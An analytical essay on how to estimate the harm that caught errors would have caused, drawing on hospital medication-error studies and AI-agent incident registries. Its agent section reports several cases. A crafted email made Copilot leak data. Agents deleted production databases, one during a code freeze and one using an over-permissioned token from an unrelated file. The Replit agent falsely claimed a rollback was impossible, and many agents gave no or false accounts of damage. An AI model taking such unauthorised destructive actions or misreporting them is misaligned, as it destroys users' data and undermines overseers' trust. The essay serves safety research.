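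A hospital could correct the share by measuring $r_1/r_0$. Researchers would have to find all the errors on some wards, follow them up and check which ones staff had reported. But that work would already give the harm rate for those wards, so the correction would save effort only if the hospital applied it to later reports. It would fail as soon as reporting habits changed.

### Reports about AI agents

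Collections of agent failures have the same problem, and another is that many of their records describe attacks that researchers staged. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. They count harm as "realized" only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. For example, researchers showed in 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. No leak of customer data was documented, so Kumar and colleagues record the case as a demonstration without realized harm.

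In 336 of the records, a system built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm. This doesn't mean that a quarter of agent mistakes do damage. The share depends almost entirely on how an event became public:

| How the event became public | Realized harm, all records | Realized harm, generative system acted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 92 of 110 (84%) | 44 of 56 (79%) |
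| Safety failure, with no attacker | 87 of 92 (95%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 2 of 199 (1%) | 2 of 164 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 3 of 86 (3%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| All | 184 of 487 (38%) | 81 of 336 (24%) |

The 24% is an average across two very different groups. Harm occurred in 83% of recorded attacks and safety failures, but in about 1% of recorded disclosures and demonstrations. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the overall share would fall even if no agent became safer.

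A single website shows how fragile the figure is. It supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realized harm, and removing it raises the share to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole websites instead of individual records, they got an interval of 15% to 38%, and even this describes only uncertainty within the registry. They state plainly that the registry can't provide failure rates, because it contains no count of all the times that people ran agents. They also note that "controls that hold are seldom reported", so blocked actions are especially likely to be missing. (Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.)

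The 95% for safety failures is closer to the Finnish complaints, even though it may look like the best match for an ordinary agent mistake. Mistakes without an attacker tend to become public because they did damage. If an agent deletes a folder that nobody wanted, the user has nothing to post about.

Selection can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Among the 336 records, realized harm occurred in 54% of those with fully autonomous agents and 8% of those where a person had to approve important actions. But more than half of the fully autonomous records are attacks or safety failures, compared with 2 of the 25 records with approval. Both of those 2 involved harm. The 8% is low because the other 23 are disclosures and demonstrations in which nobody was hurt, so it doesn't show whether approval prevents harm.

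Some collections deliberately leave out harmless events. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from two public repositories and excluded candidates in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. This made sense for their aim of classifying failures, but it means the incidents can't be used to calculate a harm rate.

### When the damage is permanent

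Kumar and colleagues could not analyse whether anyone could undo the damage, because too few of their sources cover it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, have better evidence for one type of damage. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, mostly from software projects' bug trackers. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described weaknesses without a demonstrated impact.

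Zhong and colleagues also looked at recovery in the 207 reports of harm or attacks. Where recoverability was known, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair, often because a version-control system still had the old file. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's whole home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

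The 40% covers only cases serious enough to report, so it isn't a harm rate for executed agent errors either. Developers rarely open a bug report about a file they restored in ten seconds, so the true share of file damage that nobody can undo is probably lower. Secret leaks, which made up 17% of the operations in these reports, skew the figure the other way because they can't be undone and a user may never find out about one. In 8% of reports where the user's awareness was known, the user remained unaware, and the case became public only because security researchers described it.

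The best-known agent accidents ended in recovery. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, a study that also includes experiments on database damage, describe three:

- **Replit, July 2025.** Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, the agent deleted the production database, the one with the application's live data. It then told him that a rollback was impossible. Replit's own rollback feature restored the data.
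- **DataTalks.Club, February 2026.** An agent was moving the organisation's cloud infrastructure when it ran `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes all the resources on a list. The list was out of date, and the command deleted the production database together with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a copy that Amazon held internally.
- **PocketOS, April 2026.** An agent working on a test system ran into a login problem. It found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from separate backups and later changed its system to delay deletions.

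In all three cases, a backup or rollback outside the agent's reach saved the data, so whether the cases count as harm depends on the definition. Kumar and colleagues describe the Replit deletion as real data loss. If only permanent losses count as harm, the deletion of the database doesn't qualify because the data was recovered, but an outage can still cost money that is never recovered.

The harm from the DataTalks.Club deletion would have been hard to predict if a safeguard had blocked the command. An expert who knew that the backups would disappear with the database would have had good reason to predict permanent loss, but would have been wrong because the provider had a copy that the customer didn't control. A panel needs to know about every backup, including the provider's, and even then the provider may not agree to restore the data from its copy.

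The data was recovered in all three cases, but that doesn't show that deleting a database is safe. Journalists and engineers wrote about these cases because they were dramatic, and a hosting company may try harder to help a customer whose accident is in the news. Many of the agents that Zhong and colleagues studied also worked on people's own computers, where no provider keeps a backup.

The outcomes given in incident reports need checking before anyone uses them, because an agent's account can be wrong, as Replit's agent was about the rollback. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) recommends establishing what happened from logs, the state of the database and backups instead. In the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% gave false accounts.

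News stories can be wrong as well. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to compare 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, date or model name, and found that 2 contradicted their sources. In one of these, the headline was that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

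### Finding rare harms and testing judges

Reports are still the best way to find out *which* harms are possible, especially rare ones. Suppose one dangerous medication error in 1,000 kills the patient. A follow-up study of 133 such errors, the number in the adult bedside study, would have only a 12% chance of including a death. The Finnish authority's files contain 21 deaths. Serious harm also isn't limited to injections, since 72% of the medicines involved in the fatal and severe cases were oral. A panel therefore shouldn't dismiss an error just because the drug is taken by mouth, although this figure doesn't mean tablets are more dangerous than injections, because patients take far more tablets.

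Incident reports have revealed a gap in the safety testing of agents. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used test of AI agents, involve an attacker who hides instructions in material the agent reads. Kumar and colleagues found 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. An agent can pass every InjecAgent case and still delete a customer's database while trying to fix a bug.

Researchers can also turn a report into a repeatable test. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents on isolated systems, each with a control version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. In the Replit test, an agent has to fix a bug in a project whose automated checks use the production database. In the control, the checks use a temporary database. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the test runs and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all the rebuilt incidents, five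 models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. So the reports do identify real hazards. But the percentages measure how often a model makes a mistake when the hazard is present, not how often such mistakes do harm in ordinary use.

Finally, reports supply seed cases with known outcomes. Experts can judge these cases without knowing how they ended, and their answers can then be compared with what happened. But a test built only from reports would reward a judge who always answers "harmful". On the Finnish cases, that judge would be right about all 49 assessable errors that reached a patient. The test therefore also needs escaped errors that did no harm. A few could come from file-damage reports that ended in an easy recovery, but most would have to come from logs of everyday agent runs that nobody had a reason to report. Famous cases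 are also poor tests, because an expert who remembers the Replit story would recall the outcome instead of predicting it.

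## Orders that went ahead despite a warning

In many hospitals, prescribing software checks each order and alerts the doctor if, for example, the dose looks too high or the patient has a recorded allergy. The doctor can change the order or *override* the alert and go ahead. An overridden order resembles an intercepted error more closely than most escaped errors do, because the same safeguard flagged it at the same stage. But the order went through, so researchers can see what happened to the patient. The software also logs every alert, so harmless cases don't go missing as they do from incident reports.

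Doctors override alerts very often, but researchers rarely study what happens afterwards. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Only five of the studies looked for adverse drug events.

### Six intensive care units in Boston

The most informative of the five studies covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital from July 2016 to April 2017. Staff overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. The researchers selected 2,448 of these overrides, using a pilot study to choose alerts that mattered clinically. Two pharmacists compared each override with criteria written in advance, such as whether the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. They judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate.

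Patients received the drug in 1,636 of the 2,448 cases. Two reviewers, who didn't know whether the pharmacists had approved of the override, read a summary of each chart and decided whether the drug had injured the patient. They found 56 ADEs, or 3.4 per 100 orders carried out. Only 4 of these were "definite", meaning that nothing except the drug could have caused the harm. The other 52 were "potential", which here means that the drug *may* have caused the problem, though the term usually means an error without injury. Delirium is a typical example, since either a sedative or severe illness can cause it. Counting only the definite cases gives a rate of 0.24 per 100 orders.

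The researchers counted a QTc interval above 500 milliseconds as an ADE, and at least 36 of the 56 events were of this kind. This finding on a heart tracing signals a risk of dangerous rhythms, but the patient may feel nothing, so it is not an injury in the ordinary sense. Excluding these events lowers the rate to 1.2%. One patient, however, whose QTc was already 535 milliseconds on admission, received two new drugs on top of one taken at home, went into cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers judged the override only possibly to blame.

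The researchers report 16.5 ADEs per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. These figures appear to be simple averages across five types of alert, because they match the averages of the separate rates that Poly and colleagues list:

| Type of alert | Overrides studied | ADEs per 100, inappropriate | ADEs per 100, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 1,806 | 11.4 | 2.0 |
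| Kidney function | 303 | 30.8 | 0 |
| Drug allergy | 277 | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Dose | 41 | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Risky in old age | 21 | 11.1 | 0 |

A simple average gives the 21 overrides of old-age alerts as much weight as the 1,806 overrides of interaction alerts. The rate of 30.8 for kidney alerts raises the average most, but only about 38 of those overrides were inappropriate. The interaction rates of 11.4 and 2.0 are a better guide because they cover nearly three-quarters of the sample.

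The study's other main result is that the odds of an ADE were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override (95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). That interval is too narrow for 56 events. The standard error of the log odds ratio is at least $\sqrt{4/56} \approx 0.27$, so the interval should be at least as wide as about 3.6 to 10.4. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because inappropriate overrides had the higher rate for all five types of alert.

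### Fewer injuries in two related studies

An earlier study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), covered 47,449 overrides from 2009 to 2011. In a random sample of these, patients received 366 of the orders, and the researchers found 7 adverse drug events among those 366 (1.9%). AHRQ PSNet's entry of the same title (2017) mentions more than 47,000 overrides and 7 adverse drug events but omits the 366, so a reader who divided 7 by 47,000 would get a harm rate more than a hundred times too low.

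In *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018) examined 1,418 overrides of high-dose alerts in the same six units and judged 88.8% of them appropriate. Patients received the drug in 811 cases, and 11 of those (1.4%) involved an adverse drug event. Four of the events were definite, including a fall in blood pressure to 74/45 after a large dose of a heart drug.

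Ten of the 11 ADEs followed appropriate overrides. Wong and colleagues classify all ten as non-preventable because ordering the high dose was reasonable, so these were side effects rather than the results of errors. In the eleventh case, nobody had adjusted an antibiotic dose for the patient's failing kidneys. The patient became confused, but the drug was only a possible cause.

The harm rate for errors that reached the patient is therefore 1 in 20, or 5% (Wilson interval 0.9% to 24%). Wong and colleagues report that this is significantly higher than the rate after appropriate overrides, which was 10 in 791 (*p* < 0.001). But Fisher's exact test, which they used, gives *p* = 0.24 for these counts. The study is too small to show whether inappropriate high doses did more harm.

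After the overrides, 139 of the 159 inappropriate orders never reached the patient, probably because a pharmacist, nurse or another doctor noticed the problem. Fifteen of the 1,418 overrides appeared to be typing or selection errors, such as an extra zero at the end of a dose, and none of these seems to have caused any of the 11 ADEs. If the doctors had heeded the alerts on all 159 inappropriate orders, they would have prevented at most one ADE, or 0.6 per 100 such orders.

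### Doctors choose which alerts to override

Overrides would be an ideal natural experiment if doctors ignored alerts at random. In practice, a doctor is more likely to go ahead when the order seems safe and to cancel it when the alert reveals a real mistake. The harm rate after overrides then understates how dangerous the cancelled orders would have been. (Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcomes are known only for the cases that someone let through.)

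Monitoring could also make overridden orders look safer. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that "Will Monitor as Recommended" was the most common reason for overriding an interaction alert at a Saudi hospital, at 33%. In the high-dose study, staff stopped, switched or reduced the drug in 9 of the 11 cases with an ADE, which may have kept some injuries from getting worse. If a distracted doctor had signed the same order without seeing an alert, the patient might not have been monitored. But selecting "will monitor" from a menu doesn't mean that anyone monitored the patient, and Poly and colleagues point out that the studies don't confirm it.

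How selectively doctors override alerts depends on how much thought they give each one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit. A doctor who overrides every alert isn't picking the ones that are safe to override, so habitual overriding is bad for patients but makes the harm rate among overridden orders a better guide to the harm that catching errors prevents.

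In one year, doctors at one hospital overrode all 42,195 alerts about drugs and kidney function. The data therefore left out no orders that doctors had cancelled after an alert, so their choices about which alerts to heed could not have biased the result. Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and found 5 ADEs, 4 of them among the roughly 100 overrides they judged inappropriate. That rate of about 4% is lower than the 11.4% for inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts in Boston, but it is based on only 4 events, and the drugs were different.

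Doctors may override even alerts about more serious dangers. In the six Boston units, they overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients, but reviewers judged that 18 of the 21 overrides studied were inappropriate.

A high override rate doesn't solve the problem for estimates of averted harm. Suppose doctors override 90% of alerts and 3% of those orders cause harm. If the cancelled 10% would have caused harm three times as often, the rate across all flagged orders would be

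$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 9\% = 3.6\%,$$

which is close to the observed 3%. But the alert system prevents harm only through the cancelled orders, and for those the right figure is 9%. Using 3% would understate the averted harm by a factor of three.

Comparing heeded alerts with overridden ones doesn't reveal that missing 9% either. *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003) sampled 67 alerts that led doctors not to prescribe the drug and 122 that they overrode. There were no ADEs in the first group and three in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even a large difference would show only that patients who don't take a drug avoid its side effects, and wouldn't show what the drug would have done to the patients whose doctors cancelled it.

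### Many alerts are false alarms

An alert means that an order matched a rule, but often nothing is wrong with the order. In the six Boston units, the software warned about two blood thinners when a doctor was stopping one and starting the other. About half of the kidney alerts concerned minerals such as potassium, and the researchers considered those alerts clinically insignificant. Many allergy alerts for acetaminophen (paracetamol) appeared because the patient had a recorded allergy to a tablet combining it with another drug, such as oxycodone.

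*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found a similar pattern among 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at another hospital. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Half of all alerts were for combinations of two blood thinners.

A harm rate across all overrides therefore mixes errors with perfectly good prescriptions. If $q$ is the share of overridden orders that really were errors, $h_e$ the harm rate for those errors and $h_f$ the rate of side effects after false alarms, then

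$$\text{rate over all overrides} = q\,h_e + (1-q)\,h_f.$$

Suppose one override in five is an error, 10% of these errors injure the patient, and 1% of the other overrides cause side effects. Then 2.8% of all overrides cause harm, but the right rate for estimating how many intercepted errors would have done harm is still 10%. A hospital that counts every heeded alert as an intercepted error would overestimate the harm prevented if it used 10%, because doctors also cancel some good orders when an alert worries them. It should first estimate how many of the cancelled orders were errors.

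Reviewers must again use judgment to separate errors from false alarms. In the six-unit study, they judged 82% of overridden interaction alerts appropriate. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined 15 interaction alerts that doctors at the same hospital had dismissed as inaccurate during overlapping months, and found none of the overrides appropriate. It counted an override as inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at any risk of harm, however rare. These 15 alerts were an unusual group, but such a strict rule would also count many harmless overrides as errors, which would lower the share of errors that cause harm.

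The same criteria classified continuing a patient's home medicine as inappropriate if the chart showed a possible bad reaction during the hospital stay. An order could therefore count as a mistake because of its outcome, which makes mistakes look more harmful than they were. This study didn't measure harm, so the rule couldn't distort its results, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of harm rates.

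On the other hand, the Boston researchers may have missed some harm because they looked for ADEs only during the hospital stay. Many of the alerts for "contraindicated" combinations involved simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and muscle damage from such a combination would usually take longer to appear than a typical stay in intensive care. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no ADEs after 43 overrides of contraindicated interactions, but with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as 8%.

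### When doctors decline a pharmacist's advice

Pharmacists' recommendations would test a panel like the one in Qatar better than computer alerts would, because that panel judged pharmacists' interventions. When a doctor declines a recommendation, the treatment goes ahead as ordered. Researchers could follow those patients, ask a panel to rate the original problems without knowing the outcomes, and compare the ratings with the outcomes.

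Published research seems to lack such follow-up. *Physicians' acceptance of pharmacists' interventions in daily hospital practice* lists harm to patients after a declined recommendation among the topics that still need study.

Doctors accept most recommendations, which leaves few rejected ones to study. In *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system*, a study of Chinese hospitals, they declined 41 of 1,287. In *Drug-related problems in hospitalized patients with chronic kidney diseases*, they rejected 67 of 463. Even if one in ten of those 67 cases led to an injury, there would be only about seven injuries to study, so several hospitals would have to combine their data.

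The declined recommendations would also be a biased sample. Doctors disagreed with the pharmacist in 61 of the 67 rejections and 23 of the 41. Sometimes the doctor had a good reason, such as putting a patient's quality of life ahead of a guideline. A harm rate from these cases would probably be too low to apply to the recommendations doctors accepted, but it would at least come from problems a pharmacist thought worth raising.

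### When a person approves a flagged agent action

The same thing happens when a safeguard flags an AI agent's action, such as deleting a folder of customer records, and a person approves it anyway. The action goes ahead, so its effects can be observed.

There don't seem to be any published figures on how often such approvals end in harm. The Agent Incident Registry can't provide a rate because it doesn't count the approvals that ended without harm.

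Companies could collect this evidence from their own logs, though an ordinary record of commands and clicks would not be enough. For each flagged action, the log would have to record:

- the exact command, what it would affect and which rule flagged it
- what the warning told the person, whether they approved or declined, how long they took and any reason they gave
- any change or precaution before the command ran, such as a narrower target or a fresh backup
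- whether the command ran to completion, since many overridden drug orders never reached the patient
- the state of the files, accounts or data before and after, taken from the systems themselves and not from the agent's own account
- any loss that emerged later, what people did to repair it and what they could not recover
- whether the action was a mistake, as judged by reviewers who don't know how it turned out

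The log should also include declined actions, even though they have no outcomes. Otherwise nobody could check whether people mainly approve safe actions. The last item is especially important if a tool asks permission for every command of a certain type. Most approvals will then be for routine work, so a low overall harm rate would be weak evidence about the agent's mistakes.

If 5% of approved mistakes cause permanent damage, a company's reviewers would need about 460 approved mistakes to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. If one approval in ten is a mistake, they would have to examine about 4,600 approvals to find that many.

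## Expert panels tested against known outcomes

A panel that estimates averted harm normally doesn't find out whether it was right. Researchers can test its judgment by giving it uncaught errors and withholding what happened to the patients. Dean and Barber ran the best-known test of this kind in *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors* (1999). Thirty health professionals from four UK hospitals scored 50 medication errors by their potential effect on the patient, from 0 (no effect) to 10 (death). Sixteen of the errors came from published reports that gave the actual outcome.

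*Measuring the Severity of Prescribing Errors* (Garfield, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) describes a clear relationship between the judges' scores for those 16 cases and the harm that patients had suffered.

Dean and Barber also calculated how many judges a panel needs. Their measure, the generalizability coefficient, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between errors, as opposed to disagreement between judges. In its simplest form, for the average of $n$ judges,

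$$G = \frac{V_{\text{errors}}}{V_{\text{errors}} + V_{\text{judges}}/n}.$$

They wanted a coefficient above 0.8, which required at least four judges. The Malaysian study *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates* quotes 0.859 for five judges on this scale. By the formula, that corresponds to about 0.55 for one judge, so nearly half of the variation in one judge's scores comes from the judge rather than the error. Adding judges averages out these differences, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. If every pharmacist wrongly believes that most overdoses injure the patient, a panel of ten will overestimate the harm as much as a panel of four.

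Franklin, Assunção-Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a method to assess the severity of medication administration errors*, repeated the test with 30 professionals in Brazil. Three judges were enough there, and the scores were largely in line with the 16 known outcomes. Because all 16 outcomes were harmful, the test could show whether judges can tell a mild injury from a severe one, but not whether they can recognise an error that would cause no harm.

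Few rating scales have had even this much testing. Garfield and colleagues found 40 scales for the severity of prescribing errors, 30 of them for potential harm, and evidence of validity for only five. On one American index, ratings of potential harm matched the actual harm in 74% of cases, and a simplified version reached 81% to 84%. A study by Ridley's team found no relationship at all between potential harm and apparent actual harm. (Bryony Dean Franklin is an author of the original scale, the Brazilian test and the review, which discloses the overlap.)

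### Asking for probabilities

A score from 0 to 10 can't be used to estimate averted harm, because a 5 could mean a certain moderate injury or an even chance of death. A team at the University of Bath therefore asked judges for probabilities (Al Atassi, Chan and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset for "Validity and reliability of a method"*). Thirty doctors, nurses and pharmacists rated 50 errors, 15 of them with a known outcome, on both the older scale and the new one. Two weeks later they rated ten of the errors again.

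The questionnaire, the University of Bath's *Scoring medication errors using a new system*, asks for the percentage likelihood of each of five levels of consequence, which must add up to 100%. In its first worked example, a patient gets paracetamol tablets a week past their expiry date, and the scores are 99% "negligible" and 1% "minor". In the second, staff fail to respond to very high levels of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, and the scores are 25% "minor", 50% "moderate", 24.5% "major" and 0.5% "catastrophic".

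The average scores again rose with the known outcomes, and the outcome groups didn't overlap. The two scales also agreed almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). This agreement doesn't show that the scores are the right size, because the correlation would be the same if every score on one scale were three times too high. The scales may even agree because the judges expressed the same sense of severity twice, once as a score and once as a set of percentages.

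The percentages are also hard to read as chances of injury. The five levels come from the UK's National Patient Safety Agency, and every definition except the last mixes injuries with events:

| Level | Injury | Event that also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minimal, with little or no treatment | Wrong medicine dispensed but not taken |
| Minor | Minor injury or illness | Wrong drug or dose given, no adverse effects |
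| Moderate | Injury that needs professional treatment | Wrong drug or dose given, *potential* adverse effects |
| Major | Long-term disability | Wrong drug or dose given, adverse effects |
| Catastrophic | Death or multiple permanent injuries | (none) |

One of the 50 errors is a single dose of lithium at twice the prescribed amount. A judge who is sure that the dose would have no effect could put 100% on "negligible", based on the injury, or 100% on "minor", based on the event. No combination of the five percentages gives the probability that the patient would have been hurt.

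Judges also had to imagine a "typical patient", because the questionnaire gives no full clinical history. That could lead them to underestimate harm. For example, if a double dose harms only the one patient in ten whose kidneys are failing, a judge picturing the typical patient would expect no harm, but a hundred such errors would still cause ten injuries.

### Ranking errors and predicting harm

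All these tests measure *discrimination*, which is the ability to rank worse cases above milder ones. An averted-harm estimate needs *calibration* as well. A panel is calibrated if, among all the errors to which it gives a probability $p$, the share that do harm is also $p$:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{panel's probability} = p) = p.$$

A panel can rank errors correctly by their risk of harm (discrimination) and still be far off on the size of that risk (calibration). Suppose it gives three groups of errors a 10%, 40% and 60% chance of harm, and the true rates are 1%, 4% and 6%. Its ranking is correct, but its estimate of averted harm is ten times too high.

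A single case cannot show whether a panel's estimate of harm was accurate. If a panel gives an error a 40% chance of harm and the patient is injured, the panel may have been right, or the true chance may have been 4% and the patient unlucky. Testing the estimate requires collecting many errors that the panel rated at 40% and counting how many injured the patient.

Published cases can't be used for that count because journals choose them for being notable. Some researchers also choose the mix of outcomes themselves. In *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, a panel of seven scored 15 errors with injected drugs, of which five had minor outcomes, five moderate and five severe. That is a sensible way to test ranking, but it sets the share of severe outcomes at a third. By contrast, 3% of the 133 dangerous errors in the adult bedside study had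 serious or life-threatening results.

The range of cases also makes ranking easier than it would be in practice. The Bath list includes a patient who got one vitamin B tablet instead of two. In the University of Bath follow-up survey, it also includes a patient whose antibiotic was mixed with concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart, and injected quickly. Anyone with clinical training can put those in order. Most errors that a hospital pharmacist stops fall between them, and two doses that are each 50% too high would be harder to rank. This might explain why Ridley's team found no relationship, if their errors came from ordinary practice.

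Reviewers can also agree with each other and still be poorly calibrated. In the Sydney prescribing trial, Westbrook and colleagues checked whether their pharmacists gave the same errors the same potential-harm scores, and in the second round they agreed perfectly on severity (a kappa of 1.0). The pharmacists rated 180 errors as able to cause permanent harm or death, but the panels that later looked for actual harm found only one error with a serious result. The pharmacists were scoring what each error *could* do, and many of the orders never reached a child, so the difference doesn't mean they scored the errors wrongly. It does mean that anyone who used their scores as predictions would have greatly overestimated the serious harm that occurred.

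A hospital could use about 20 uncaught errors to check whether a panel's harm estimates are far off. Say the panel, unaware of the outcomes, gives each error a 40% chance of having done harm. If the panel is right, about eight of the errors will have done harm, and there is only a 5% chance that four or fewer did. If the true rate is 7.5%, one or two will have done harm, and the chance of five or more is about 1%. The errors would have to come from a search that finds harmless errors as well as harmful ones, such as an audit of every order. The Bath study can't be reused for this check because it has only 15 outcomes, and only bona fide researchers can get the judges' answers.

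### The probabilities that hospitals use

Hospitals already use such probabilities to show that pharmacists are worth their salaries. *Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital* (Gallagher, Byrne and colleagues, 2014) covers 4,257 interventions that pharmacists in Cork, Ireland, made during 2012. Its five-step scale came from a 2001 American study and was also used in the later study of newborns in Qatar.

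| Probability of harm | Example | Interventions | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switch to a cheaper equivalent drug | 840 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Regular bone-protecting drug missing from the chart | 683 | 7 |
| 0.1 | Antibiotic twice a day instead of three times | 1,514 | 151 |
| 0.4 | Dose of a diabetes drug not reduced despite poor kidney function | 1,101 | 440 |
| 0.6 | Two interacting heart drugs, with no reduction in the dose of one | 119 | 71 |
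| All | | 4,257 | 670 |

Gallagher and colleagues valued each expected injury at €1,057, which gives their total of about €708,000. The 670 expected injuries equal 15.7% of all the interventions, or 19.6% of the 3,417 interventions they judged to have prevented a potential ADE.

As in Qatar, most of the total comes from interventions rated 0.4. Rating those 1,101 interventions 0.1 instead would cut the total from 670 to 340. The scale has no value between the two, so a rater who thinks an error would injure one patient in five has to choose half or double that rate.

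One author assigned nearly all the probabilities, without access to the patients' medical records. Two academic pharmacists checked a random sample of 100, and agreement among the three averaged 0.74. Almost all of these ratings were within one step of each other, which Gallagher and colleagues found reassuring. But one step can be the difference between 0.1 and 0.4, a fourfold change in expected harm.

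The ratings of missing medicines look particularly high. The most common problem, with 1,820 cases, was that a patient's regular medicine wasn't on the hospital chart. About 710 of these omissions (39%) were given a 0.4 probability of causing injury, and they account for about 284 of the 670 expected injuries. Some omissions are dangerous, such as a missing epilepsy drug, and one that lasts a whole hospital stay is worse than a single missed dose. But it is hard to believe that two in five of those 710 would have injured the patient.

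The probabilities are far higher in a study of a kidney ward in Taiwan. *The cost-saving effect and prevention of medication errors by clinical pharmacist intervention* (Chen, Hsiao and colleagues, 2017) compared the year before a pharmacist joined the ward full-time with the year after. Ten pharmacists voted on a probability for each *type* of intervention, using the same five steps, so every intervention of one type got the same probability, however large or small the mistake.

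| Study | Interventions | Expected injuries | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yakti and colleagues, Qatar | 513 | 67 | 13% |
| Gallagher and colleagues, Cork | 4,257 | 670 | 16% |
| Chen and colleagues, Taiwan, year before | 824 | 338 | 41% |
| Chen and colleagues, Taiwan, year after | 1,977 | 734 | 37% |

Kidney patients are more vulnerable to drug errors, which could justify a higher average. But the interventions also included 449 data-entry errors and 53 breaches of insurance or hospital rules over the two years.

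The Taiwanese figure of 734 prevented injuries also looks too high for the number of admissions. The ward had 937 admissions in the year after the pharmacist arrived, so 734 would be 78 prevented injuries per 100 admissions. The Boston cohort had fewer than 2 preventable ADEs per 100 admissions. Even on a ward full of very sick patients, the lack of a pharmacist's corrections would hardly raise the rate from 2 to 78.

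If the ward pharmacist prevented about 400 more injuries than the pharmacists who had checked orders from the dispensary the year before, then about 400 injuries should have happened in that earlier year, or roughly one for every two admissions. The number would be lower if some of the extra interventions improved treatment that nobody would have called an error. Chen and colleagues didn't count actual injuries, but they found that the average stay fell from 13.2 to 11.1 days, and they credit the pharmacist. They assume that an injury adds two days to a stay, so 400 fewer injuries would shorten the average stay by only about 0.9 days. Either each injury added much more than two days, or something else also shortened the stays.

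The Cork estimate of 670 injuries comes to 31 per 100 among the 2,147 patients for whom pharmacists intervened. It looks modest by the same standard only when spread across all of the roughly 32,000 admissions, at 2 per 100.

Some studies grade the harm that pharmacists avoided without estimating how likely it was. *The Impacts of Clinical Pharmacists' Interventions on Clinical Significance and Cost Avoidance* (Al-Maqbali, Taqi and colleagues, 2022) reports that pharmacists in Oman avoided major harm in 13.8% of 1,969 accepted interventions and moderate harm in 58.2%. Taken literally, these figures mean that 72% of the patients' problems would have led to at least moderate harm. But the paper defines a major intervention as one that "may have prevented" major harm, so its results count possible harm as harm avoided. The pharmacists who made the interventions also graded them, and nobody reviewed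 the grades.

### A thousand intercepted errors

Suppose a hospital's pharmacists intercept 1,000 errors in a year and a panel expects that 300 of them would have done harm. The average probability is 30%, between the figures from Cork and Taiwan. The follow-up studies of escaped errors give very different totals:

| Escaped errors used for comparison | Harm rate | Injuries per 1,000 | The panel's 300 is higher by a factor of |
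|---|---|---|---|
| All errors found, trivial ones included | about 1% | 10 | 30 |
| Dangerous-looking prescriptions for children, whether or not they took effect | 3.4% | 34 | 9 |
| Doses for adults with errors judged able to cause serious harm | 7.5% | 75 | 4 |
| Dangerous prescribing errors that reached a child | 10.9% | 109 | 2.8 |
| Potentially serious errors in giving drugs to children | 16% | 160 | 1.9 |

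The 1% rate is an unfair test for a panel that judged only dangerous errors. It is more relevant when pharmacists record every change they make. Many of the interventions in Cork involved stomach-acid drugs and were often made to save money or remove a duplicate.

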